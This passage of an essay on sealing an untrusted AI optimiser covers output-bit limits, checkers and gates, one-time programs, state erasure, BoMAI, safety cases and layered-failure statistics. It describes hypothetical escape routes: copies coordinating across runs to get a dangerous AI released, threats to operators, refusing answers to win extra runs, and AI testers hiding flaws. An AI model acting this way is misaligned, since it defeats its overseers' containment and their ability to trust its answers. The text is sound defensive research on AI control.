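The checker then has to confirm that no shorter or earlier solution exists, which checking the solution itself doesn't establish. The post does this with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether there is a solution shorter than n bits, or whether there is one of a given length that begins with given bits. A 1,000-bit solution takes about 10 questions to find its length and about 1,000 more to find its contents, and each answer, yes or no, needs a proof.

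If the operators could watch this process, the optimiser could stop cooperating after any question, which gives about 1,000 possible outcomes, or 10 bits. The gate should therefore release either the complete solution or nothing, which leaves two outcomes, or one bit. This bound holds however intelligent the optimiser is, if the checker and the gate work correctly. The post notes that although nobody has chosen the canonical solution for a malicious purpose, it can still be unsafe for all the usual reasons, as Gwern also pointed out.

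### Proving things to a weak verifier

Confirming that something does not exist often takes an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In a standard example, a colour-blind person holds two balls that a friend claims are different colours. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and will be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Being cleverer doesn't help the friend as long as the coin tosses stay secret. In a sealed run, the verifier's random numbers come from the recorded input, so the host must prevent the optimiser from reading them before it replies.

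A fast verifier can use random questions like these to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long the solution takes. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* relies on this theorem but doesn't settle how much extra work the prover must do. "Doubly efficient" proofs limit that work, so that an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less.

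These proofs normally fail when the computation consults something outside mathematics, such as a person's judgement or the web. Researchers have therefore studied debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weak judge, but this assumes that the AIs are equally able and that one is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when at most a small fraction ε of the judgements change.

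In one of their protocols, the prover commits to a complete list of the questions and judgements in the computation, using a hash that prevents later changes. It then proves that the result follows from this list. The verifier picks a random sample of the questions, with a size proportional to 1/ε, and asks the real person. If more than 1% of the judgements are false, 500 random checks have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. Sampling was a poor way to check the replay of a run because one altered segment could change the answer, but here robustness prevents a single false judgement from doing so.

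Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. They also have a protocol that needs only a single query when the information has a strong algebraic structure, such as a database encoded in a particular way.

Their protocols give two kinds of guarantee. Statistical soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, apart from a tiny chance of error, so it provides a limit. Computational soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time and relies on cryptographic assumptions, so it provides a conditional limit. For robust computations, the protocols with computational soundness allow faster verification and use a fixed number of rounds, while those with statistical soundness need more rounds as the computation gets deeper.

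### Programs check before people read

Automatic checks should run before any person reads the answer, because an answer they would reject may persuade a human reader but not a program that multiplies two numbers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check. Human inspection of a long, free-form answer only delays a failure, because a more capable optimiser is more likely to write something that gets past the reader.

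The checker runs inside the seal after the optimiser has stopped. It tests the answer's length and format, then its correctness, then its canonical form, and passes it to the gate only if it passes all three tests. Every rejection should produce the same message, because giving a reason such as "error in line 40" adds output bits. The checker reads data that the optimiser wrote, and a bug in how it reads them could let the optimiser take control of it, which is a reason to keep the checker as small as the interpreter. In an encrypted run, the checks happen before decryption, as with the arbiter in Christiano's cryptographic box.

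People are more useful before the run, when the optimiser has written nothing that could influence them. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that a proof can pass a checking program such as Lean and still prove the wrong theorem, because somebody has to translate the question into formal language. Suppose the operators ask for a proof that every program meeting a specification is safe. If the specification contradicts itself, no program meets it, and the theorem is true but worthless. Several people should therefore audit the formal question and look for cases where it means something unintended.

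### Why most counterfactual answers have no check

Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, but there is no comparable check on what a person would have advised after a week that never took place. Rubi and Johannes warn that, because nobody outside can verify counterfactual outcomes, training may push an oracle towards imagined worlds that are easy to predict instead of accurate ones.

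Armstrong and O'Rourke's design avoids this because the erasure sometimes really happens. Operators could do something similar with the kind of question Leake proposes by giving it to a real person and waiting a week. That would test a model of the person on ordinary questions, but not on the questions that call for a sealed run, in which the hypothetical person has computing tools that no real person has.

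Programs can check that the host carried out the evaluation correctly, either by comparing copies or by using an interactive proof. But a correctly executed model of a person may still be a poor model, and the modelled person may have trusted a bad result from the optimiser. The person's reasoning is also unlikely to be robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because a long chain of thought can depend on one early judgement, and the optimiser's message may change that judgement.

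If the person's reply includes a proof, or a design with a formal specification, the checker can verify that part, release it and discard the rest. A judgement about what an AI should value has no specification to check it against, so operators can only keep the list of possible answers short and decide before the run how they will respond to each one.

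## Running once and keeping nothing

A short output limits how much one run can release, but every further run adds to the total. If each run can release k bits, n runs can release up to nk bits, because there are (2^k)^n = 2^(nk) possible sequences of answers. The answers to the 8,000 yes/no questions in the dispute about Fischer's method can therefore release up to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. If each run can also return a refusal, the total rises to about 12,700 bits.

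Even 20 runs can matter, because 20 yes/no answers are enough to pick one item from a list of a million. Operators who ask 20 such questions about the same plan may give the optimiser as much choice as if they had asked for one 20-bit answer.

Repeating a deterministic run on the same input is an exception to the rule of running once. The answer depends only on the recorded input, so a thousand repetitions reveal k bits in total, not 1,000k. Operators can therefore repeat the run to look for hardware faults without learning anything new, as long as they see only the agreed answer. Changing a word of the question, the random seed or the number of steps creates a new input, which may release another k bits. Giving the optimiser an extra hour after a refusal therefore counts as another run.

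A changed question also carries information into the machine. If the second question depends on the first answer, the optimiser in the second run may be able to infer that answer and how people reacted to it.

### Why a program cannot count its own runs

A program could count its runs and refuse to start twice, but the count is only data on the machine. Anyone who copied the machine's state before the first run can restore the copy, which resets the count to zero. Green (2022) calls this a reset attack in the blog post *One-Time Programs*. Preventing it requires something that people can't copy or restore to an earlier state.

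Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed combining ordinary software with very simple secure hardware in *One-Time Programs* (2008). A one-time program works on a single input, which the user can choose at the last moment, and reveals nothing about itself except the result.

The software part is a garbled circuit, a technique invented by Andrew Yao. The program's author converts the program into a circuit and gives every wire two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Each gate becomes a shuffled table of encrypted entries. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, the entries are:

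| Keys that open the entry | Key inside |
|---|---|
| a₀ and b₀ | c₀ |
| a₀ and b₁ | c₀ |
| a₁ and b₀ | c₀ |
| a₁ and b₁ | c₁ |

A user who has a₁ and b₀ can open only one entry, which contains c₀. The keys look random, so the user can't tell that c₀ stands for 0, but they can still use it to open an entry in the next gate. The last gates give the result in readable form.

The user must receive exactly one key for each input wire, because having both keys for a wire would let the user evaluate a second input. The author therefore stores each pair in a one-time memory, a device that also holds one tamper-proof bit, initially 0. When the user requests one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and returns the key. After that it returns only an error.

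In the original design, the device never touches the other key, because memory that a device accesses may leak through a side channel. Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that untouched memory doesn't leak and that nobody can reset the bit. Green instead describes the device as erasing the other key.

The usual security proof for garbled circuits doesn't cover a dishonest user who reads some keys before choosing the rest of the input. Each memory therefore also releases a random bit that masks the result. The user must open every memory to read the result, and by then has chosen the whole input.

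The user can evaluate the circuit again with the same keys, but this only produces the same answer. The hardware limits how many different inputs the program accepts, which is what a sealed run needs.

The main drawback is size, because the software part grows with the program's running time. Modern garbling methods use about 32 bytes per AND gate, so a trillion gates take 32 terabytes. A trillion gates are enough for several hundred million multiplications of 32-bit numbers, which an ordinary processor core does in less than a second. A shielded processor with a counter would avoid the huge file, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider such a processor too complex to trust, and it would use its secret key at every step.

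*One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) avoids special memories by assuming limits on how much data leaks from the device and how much memory the device contains. Operators can try to establish both limits for a machine in a shielded room, but the guarantee then depends on their measurements.

### Building one from phones and tablets

As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built the one-time memories. Eldridge, Goel, Green and colleagues tried to imitate them in *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (2022) with "counter lockboxes", which already exist in phones and cloud backup services. A lockbox stores a key under a password and destroys the key after too many wrong guesses.

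Suppose the author puts one key in a lockbox with the password 0 and the other in a lockbox with the password 1, allows one guess for each lockbox, and shuffles the lockboxes. An honest user who wants the 0 key tries 0 on both. One lockbox opens and the other destroys its key. A dishonest user can try 0 on the first lockbox and, if it opens, 1 on the second, which gives a one-in-two chance of getting both keys.

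The author can reduce that chance by splitting each key into 40 parts and shuffling 80 lockboxes. A user who wants both keys must then guess every password correctly, which has a probability of

40! × 40! / 80! ≈ 1 in 10²³.

Using 80 lockboxes for every input bit requires a lot of hardware, so Eldridge and colleagues reduce the number with error-correcting codes. A 256-bit input then needs 10,528 lockboxes and a 5,000-bit input needs 113,440. A $300 tablet appears to support up to 1,024 lockboxes, so the shorter input would need 11 tablets, costing about $3,300. Other software can use the tablets' lockboxes only if someone removes the manufacturer's restrictions. Cloud services usually provide one lockbox per account. Eldridge and colleagues call the real-world applicability of their constructions "somewhat limited".

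Their lockboxes also depend on commercial security chips and their firmware, and one successful attack would let the attacker ask more questions. They are best treated as a way to delay an attacker who has a well-equipped laboratory. Purpose-built one-time memories could limit the number of questions if neither the tamper-proof bit nor the encryption is broken.

### Adapting a design that restricts the user

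Like an enclave, a one-time program protects its contents from the user. It does not protect the user from a hostile optimiser inside it, because it would still return the optimiser's answer. The operators therefore need the same narrow output and automatic checks as before.

The security definition also lets the user learn how long the program ran and how much memory it used. For a sealed run, the operators have to fix both in advance or count them as output bits.

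Whoever prepares the one-time program has the original and could prepare another. The operators therefore need to destroy the original afterwards, or divide it among several people so that nobody can make a second copy alone. The hardware restrains the operators, so the optimiser can defeat it only by influencing them. The hardware doesn't need to stop the optimiser from restarting itself, because the interpreter stops after a fixed number of steps.

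The size problem is less serious if the operators use a one-time program only for the end of an encrypted run. The long computation runs under homomorphic encryption, and the one-time program contains the private key and the checker. It accepts one encrypted result, checks it, and decrypts only an approved answer. It must also verify a proof that the result came from the agreed computation, because a curious operator might otherwise submit a piece of the optimiser's memory for decryption.

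### Where state survives a run

Operators can erase persistent state after a run or overwrite it before the next one. Overwriting protects the next run even if an earlier erasure failed. Erasing also protects against people who might examine the machine between runs.

| Place | Method | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and caches | Power off, then reset before the first step | Conditional limit on a chip with a verified reset, otherwise a delay |
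| Main memory | Power off for several minutes, then overwrite every cell | Conditional limit |
| Disks | Leave them out, or destroy them after the run | Limit if there are none; an erase command is a delay |
| Firmware | Use chips that nothing can rewrite, or destroy the board | Conditional limit; reinstalling it is a delay |
| Logs | Keep them inside the seal and destroy them unread | Conditional limit |
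| Model weights | Load a read-only copy and check its hash | Conditional limit |
| Later training data | Use only weights fixed before the first run | Limit; removing data from a trained model is a delay |
| Operators' memories and revised questions | Write the follow-up questions before the first run | Conditional limit |

Ordinary memory chips don't clear immediately when the power is switched off. In 2008, a team led by researchers at Princeton found that they keep their contents for seconds at normal temperatures. When the team cooled the chips to about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits changed in ten minutes without power. It is therefore sensible to leave the machine off at room temperature for at least several minutes. To test whether the interpreter clears its memory before the first step, the operators can fill the memory with a known pattern and read it back after a start.

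Disks are harder to clear. Solid-state drives contain more storage than they make available to the computer, so overwriting every visible block can leave old data behind. In 2011, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested the drives' own erase commands by reading the memory chips directly. Of seven drives they could check, only four erased their data reliably, and one reported success while all of its data remained. If the run fits in memory, the machine can avoid this problem by working without a disk.

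Malware in a computer's firmware can survive both a replaced disk and a reinstalled operating system, and in 2018 the security company ESET reported such malware in real attacks. The machine's own report of its firmware is weak evidence, because altered firmware can return a copy of the original. An outside device that reads the chip directly gives better evidence, but only for chips the operators know about. Destroying the whole machine also covers components that nobody listed, and if no part is reused, it limits the state that hardware can carry over.

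A hash detects any change to a model's weights between runs, but it doesn't help if the operators deliberately train a new version. If they publish an answer, it may end up in the new version's training data. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something often only hide it, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text by storing the weights at lower precision. A model whose weights were fixed before the first run can't have learned that run's answer in training.

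People's memories can't be wiped, and an operator who has read an answer may phrase the next question differently without noticing. Replacing the operators after each run helps only if the new ones know nothing about earlier answers, which is hard to verify when those answers have changed what their organisation does. A written plan that specifies the next question for each possible answer works better. The next question still depends on the earlier answer, but only in a way the operators chose beforehand.

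### Removing the motive to influence later events

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to design an agent with no reason to influence anything after its current episode. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, and any remaining rewards are 0. The proposed room has two near-vacuum layers around it. If the pressure in either rises without authorisation, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the entire installation.

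In episode i, BoMAI chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

r(i, 0) + r(i, 1) + … + r(i, m − 1),

where m is the number of steps. Rewards in later episodes don't count. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all the rewards it is trying to obtain have been settled. Taking over the world would therefore gain it nothing.

This argument works only if BoMAI believes it, and BoMAI has to learn its beliefs from experience. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number in a certain memory cell. Both fit the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the cell. An agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the cell.

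Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory has a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so a small β makes such models unlikely. They call a model benign if, roughly, its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode caused. Their theorem is

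lim (β → 0) Pr[from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI uses is benign] = 1.

The theorem assumes that one of BoMAI's models describes the true environment, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer preliminary evidence for the memory assumption from ten simulated control tasks. The smallest successful neural networks had layers 20 units wide for a task with two variables, and up to 1,600 units wide for one with 24. Larger tasks tended to need larger networks, but this doesn't show that modelling a room and its surroundings always takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

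BoMAI could also threaten the operator with a disaster outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the disaster by doing nothing after leaving. This seems right if the operator recognises the threat and can resist it.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a sealed run that happens once and keeps nothing. It concerns what happens eventually, after an unspecified number of episodes, and BoMAI keeps its whole history so that it can learn. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans. An optimiser in a counterfactual evaluation may already know enough to make such plans when it starts.

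BoMAI also can't run in practice. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later version of the work, describe it as "not remotely tractable" because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. They hope tractable systems can copy its safety features. The design could conditionally limit the long-run incentives of an agent built this way, but operators can't impose it on an optimiser whose aims they don't know, so in a sealed run the design offers at best a delay.

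### Runs that predict one another

Rubi and Johannes distinguish whether an oracle cares about other episodes from how it reasons about its influence. An optimiser that cares only about its own run may still coordinate with other runs if it regards their choices as linked to its own.

Suppose an 8,000-bit message would lead people to build and release a dangerous AI, and 8,000 copies of an optimiser each answer one yes/no question. No copy can send the message alone, but they all run the same program, so each can predict what the others will do. If they all arrive at the same message and each gives a different bit of it as its answer, people receive the whole message. The released AI can then reward all of the copies. A seal can't prevent this by blocking communication between the runs, because there is none.

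An episodic agent ignores any reward that arrives after its episode, but it could still have a reason to supply its part of the message, because the AI might already be free. The agent could treat its own choice as evidence about what similar optimisers chose in earlier runs. Supplying its part would then make it more confident that they supplied theirs, and that a freed AI is about to intervene and give it the maximum reward before the episode ends.

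One proposed remedy is to build the optimiser to follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes and treats past choices as fixed. Such an optimiser wouldn't supply its bit merely because doing so would be evidence that the past went well. But it may not know whether it is in a real run or in another optimiser's prediction of that run, where its choice would cause the other optimiser's response. Another proposal is an oracle with a policy of rejecting every such bargain. Both remedies require control over how the optimiser reasons, so neither sets a bound unless someone has checked that reasoning.

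Coordination is difficult in practice because the copies must agree on one of 2^8,000 possible messages and work out which bit each should supply. Identical copies could do this much more easily than unrelated optimisers, which is a reason to use different programs for different questions. Leaving dates and run numbers out of the input also makes it harder for a copy to work out which bit is its own. These measures only delay coordination, because a sufficiently capable optimiser might infer the missing information.

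If the operators need only a total, the output gate can count the yes answers and release only that number. There are 8,001 possible totals for 8,000 questions, so the operators receive at most about 13 bits instead of 8,000, provided the gate works and nobody sees the individual answers.

Whether or not the optimisers coordinate, n runs of k bits can select among at most 2^(nk) futures, so operators can bound the result without settling the decision theory. But other organisations may be asking similar optimisers their own questions, and no single operator can count those runs.

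### A fixed budget of bits

Operators are most likely to want another run when the last one was unhelpful. They have spent months on the seal and received only a refusal, and a small change to the question looks harmless. An optimiser that predicts this can get more runs by refusing to answer, just as it could withhold answers until the operators loosened Fischer's restriction.

The remedy is to fix a total budget of B bits before the first run. A run with N possible outcomes uses log₂ N bits, which the operators deduct in full before it starts. They do not restore any bits after a refusal or a crash, because both count among the N outcomes. Only an exact repetition of an earlier input uses no bits. A run that can return "yes", "no" or a refusal uses 1.58 bits. Six such runs use 9.5 bits, so a seventh would exceed a budget of 10 bits.

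The budget also covers questions that depend on earlier answers. Picture all the possible histories as a tree that branches at each run, and imagine picking each branch at random with equal chances. The probability of reaching a particular end of the tree is

1 / (N₁ × N₂ × …) ≥ 2^(−B),

because no history may cost more than B bits. These probabilities add up to 1, so there can be at most 2^B ends. This is a limit, provided that the operators' choices depend on nothing else that came out of the seal.

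The size of B depends on how much selection the operators can tolerate. If the answers are effectively random draws, the formula for selecting a harmful answer in a single run still applies, with B in place of k. If the optimisers can construct plans freely, there is no such calculation, and the operators have to judge every answer they might receive.

Privacy researchers already work with a budget of this kind. Differential privacy adds noise to statistics about people, and each published statistic uses up part of a privacy budget. Eldridge and colleagues suggest using one-time programs to enforce the query limits that maintain differential privacy. Goldwasser and colleagues extend their own one-time design to programs that accept k inputs, so the hardware for a sealed run could fix the number of questions. Raising the budget would require new hardware, which is much harder to prepare on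 impulse than an edit to a document.

An operators' promise to stop only delays further runs, since the people who made it are the ones who will want to break it. The promise becomes a conditional limit if any further run needs part of a key, and the person holding that part gains nothing from the answer and has agreed to destroy it once the budget is spent. Everyone involved then has to accept before the first run that all six answers may be useless.

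## Judging the seal before the run: two worked cases

The people who built a seal are badly placed to decide whether the run may start, because they want the answer and have already spent months on the work. They should have to convince someone else in writing. Engineers call this kind of document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

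### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. The work starts at the design stage. Engineers list the hazards, meaning the possible sources of harm, and eliminate those they can. They then make the remaining hazards less likely to cause harm, or the harm less severe. Some risk always remains, and a named risk owner either accepts it or pays for further reductions. British regulators let the owner stop when the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

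If a trusted program could answer the question instead, the optimiser is the first hazard to eliminate from a sealed run. Leaving out the radio hardware eliminates another hazard, which shielding would only reduce. The British stopping rule is harder to apply. Feakins and colleagues note that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They expect the rule to help with this, but no precaution is grossly expensive compared with an unlimited harm.

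Feakins and colleagues also criticise recent safety cases for AI. Many start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design. One case supports a claim directly with evidence and gives no argument connecting the two. For a sealed run, a measurement that the walls weaken signals by 150 dB is evidence. The argument is the calculation that uses this figure to set a maximum number of leaked bits, assuming a limit on the power the machine can radiate.

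The safety case for a sealed run should therefore set out each claim with its evidence, its assumption and the person who checked it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends only on the recorded input | Proof about the interpreter; three copies agree | The three chips don't share a fault | A verification team from another organisation |
| No other program uses the hardware | Inspection; sample chips compared with the design | The installed chips match the samples | An inspector with no ties to the supplier |
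| Emissions carry less than one bit | Wall measurements and the capacity calculation | The machine can't radiate more than the stated power | An outside radio laboratory |
| The gate sends one message at a fixed time | Circuit review; tests with a crashed host | The gate's clock and power supply are separate | An engineer who didn't design the gate |
| Operators respond as planned | A signed table of responses; a rehearsal | They learn nothing else about the run | Someone with no stake in the answer |
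| Nothing from the run survives | A witnessed record of destruction | The list of parts is complete | The witness |

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tabulates the defeaters in a worked AI safety case. One step in the argument had to be removed because nothing supported it. Other defeaters remain open and show where the case needs more evidence, though they don't mean it will fail. Some would defeat an argument that the AI lacks dangerous abilities, but they matter less in this case because it relies mainly on controls. A sealed run should rely on controls alone, since nobody knows what its optimiser can do.

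### OpenAI's guidelines and two objections

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

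*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's approval process. It starts with a document explaining how the model's training shapes its behaviour, how the sandboxes contain it and how monitors watch it. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Auditors get enough access to check the claims themselves. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them.

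Only some of this applies to a sealed run. A dissent report suits one well, because it takes few resources and its author writes it before the optimiser has produced anything. Monitoring is mostly unsuitable, because it lets people outside see more of the run.

Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers under pressure to continue would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and the safety case would become a rubber stamp, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety".

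A safety case for a sealed run can partly avoid Westover's objection by making claims about the host, which people can inspect, rather than about the optimiser's intentions. How well this works depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the parts they control and usually consider intended use, not deliberate attack. If a program can check the answer, the boundary can enclose the room, the checker and the gate. If nobody can check it, the boundary must also include the people who act on the answer, and the optimiser may be trying to mislead them.

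### What 300 clean tests establish

Operators can test a seal by letting people or AI systems try to get out of it. Suppose they succeed with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of n trials without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality because nobody had died in their series of operations. The rule works well when n, the number of trials, is above 30. After 300 trials without a breach, the upper bound on p, the probability of a breach per trial, is about 1%. A bound of one in a million would take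 three million trials. If each lasted 100 hours, one machine would need about 34,000 years.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining the bounds for separate parts compounds their pessimism. Suppose a seal fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed 300 tests. Adding the ten bounds of 1% gives 10%. But if the parts fail independently, the tests amount to 300 clean tests of the whole seal, so the correct bound is 1%.

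Trials must also be independent. Repeating a deterministic run 300 times on the same input counts as one trial. Runs by 300 copies of one AI model may count as only a few trials, because the copies tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same flaws.

The larger limitation is that p describes only the testers. An optimiser that knows a flaw they have missed may get out every time, whatever their record. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one way to reduce this problem, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These models are good testers for a sandbox that will hold models of similar ability, but a sealed run may contain an optimiser more able than any available tester. An AI tester could also find a flaw and not report it.

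A test record with no breaches therefore can't show that a measure limits the optimiser rather than only delaying it. Tests are still worth doing because a single breach refutes a claim that the seal holds, and they often expose ordinary mistakes such as a badly fitted door or a forgotten cable.

### Layers that fail together

OpenAI's post also recommends several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. If three layers fail independently, each 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01³).

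Nuclear engineers distrust that multiplication because one cause can disable several safeguards. In their simplest model, a fraction β of each layer's failures affects every layer at once. For three layers, the probability of total failure is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about one in a thousand.

| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures is shared |
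|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 930 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Layers beyond the second add almost nothing unless the operators also remove shared causes. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the risk with three layers to about one in 10,000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of such failures. It includes cases in which several components shared a deficiency that would have made them fail when needed. Operators of a sealed run should likewise look for shared deficiencies without waiting for a breach.

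One supplier might make both the processor and the output gate, and use the same faulty clock circuit in each. One operator might load the program, close the shielded door and sign the inspection record. A single misunderstanding could then affect all three steps, much as one misunderstanding left several of Anthropic's test environments connected to the internet. A mistaken physical assumption can be harder to notice. If the machine radiates 30 dB more than anyone measured, the calculations for the walls, the exclusion zone and the length of the run are all wrong.

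Two separate claims can also rest on the same evaluation method, which *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* counts as a defeater. If that method is unsound, both claims lose their support.

The optimiser's ability may matter more than any of these. Suppose one optimiser in 100 can defeat all three layers and the other 99 can't defeat any. Each layer then fails 1% of the time, and so does the whole seal. Multiplying the layers' failure rates makes sense for accidents, but not when one able optimiser could defeat the layers one after another.

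### Two questions about a dam

The figures in the two cases below are illustrative. Both concern the same dam and use the same machine.

In case A, engineers have two designs for the controller that opens the floodgates. Each takes 200 on/off sensor readings as input. The theorem is that at least one combination of readings makes the designs issue different commands. Any such combination proves the theorem, but there are 2²⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

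The question in Case B is what water level a particular engineer would have recommended after a century of study with unlimited computing power. The answer is a number from 1 to 255, with each step representing 10 centimetres, and 0 means the run has failed.

The case A team writes the question as a theorem in a formal language, and several people audit it for trivial ways of satisfying it, such as a difference in an output wire that controls nothing. The team defines the canonical answer as the alphabetically first combination that works. It also gives trusted search programs a fair chance to find that answer, because if one succeeds, the team doesn't need the optimiser.

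The case B team can't formally state what makes an answer right, but they can describe a procedure that models the engineer and test the model on questions that the real engineer also answers. If the model gets 300 of these right without an error, its error rate is probably below 1% on questions of that kind. The team can't use these questions to test the advice the model would give after an imaginary century.

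In case A, the optimiser is a 10-megabyte search program that an AI system wrote, and it takes the two circuit diagrams as input. In case B, the program is a 300-megabyte model of the engineer, and the optimiser is whatever the modelled engineer decides to write. Leake's advice to be careful about such computations applies here, but the operators can't enforce it. Both programs run on the same small interpreter, with the same fixed number of steps.

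The machine has three fixed-function processors from different designers. Each runs the whole program, and a small trusted circuit compares hashes of their final memory. The processors run on batteries in a shielded room that nobody may approach. In 100 hours, each can perform at most 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A current accelerator could do that in about eight minutes, so each processor is about 770 times slower. Homomorphic encryption on an accelerator, with a 100,000-fold overhead, would allow less than a hundredth as much work in the same time.

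The reviewers judge that the interpreter, the processors and the shielded room each have a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that an optimiser could use. They expect a tenth of these flaws to affect all three layers, so the seal has about one chance in 1,000 of failing completely. This estimate is for accidental flaws and applies to both cases.

The two cases differ at the output port. In case A, a checker inside the room confirms that the two designs disagree on the proposed combination, then verifies a proof that they agree on every alphabetically earlier one. The gate sends 201 bits, one to indicate success and 200 for the combination. Since the designs determine which combination comes first, the optimiser can influence only the success bit.

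The second proof may be much harder to find than the combination, so the run may well return nothing. The operators might be tempted to stop requiring that proof, which would let the optimiser choose among any combinations that worked. If a million did, the output would rise from one bit to about 20.

In case B, the checker can confirm only that the answer is eight bits long. All 256 messages are possible, so the run outputs eight bits.

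**Release.** The gate sends its message at a time the operators set in advance. In case A, anyone can then use another computer to run both designs on the 200 readings and check that their outputs differ. If the checker and this second test each accept one false answer in 1,000, and a tenth of those errors are shared (because of a mistake in the circuit diagrams, for example), about one false answer in 10,000 passes both. The second test can't confirm that the answer is canonical, because the proof of that stays in the room, so the one-bit count still depends on the sealed checker.

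In case B, the operators look up the number in a table of responses they wrote before the run. Suppose the number is 212 and every part of the machine has worked perfectly. The engineer might really have recommended that level, or the model might be poor, or an optimiser might have persuaded the modelled engineer to choose it. Another sealed run on the same input would return 212 again, so it would not show which explanation is right.

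**Disposal.** In both cases the operators cut the power, wait for the memory to fade, and destroy the processors, the boards and the unread logs in front of a witness. The team in case A can then publish its answer and use it to correct one of the controllers. The number in case B continues to affect the water level and the engineers' later decisions, and those effects are harder to fix than a bad memory chip.

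| Illustrative figure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Most operations per processor | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Slowdown compared with an accelerator | 770 times | 770 times |
| Output bits | 1 | 8 |
| Chance that the whole seal has a usable flaw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that a false answer passes every check | 1 in 10,000 | Unknown, up to 100% |

### Stop conditions and vetoes

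A run should not begin if any claim in the safety case lacks a named checker, or if there is an open defeater against any measure that the case counts as a limit. If anyone changes the question, the program or the hardware after the review, however slightly, the reviewers have to look again. 卜 reports a similar rule in OpenAI's guidelines, under which a new finding that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected training.

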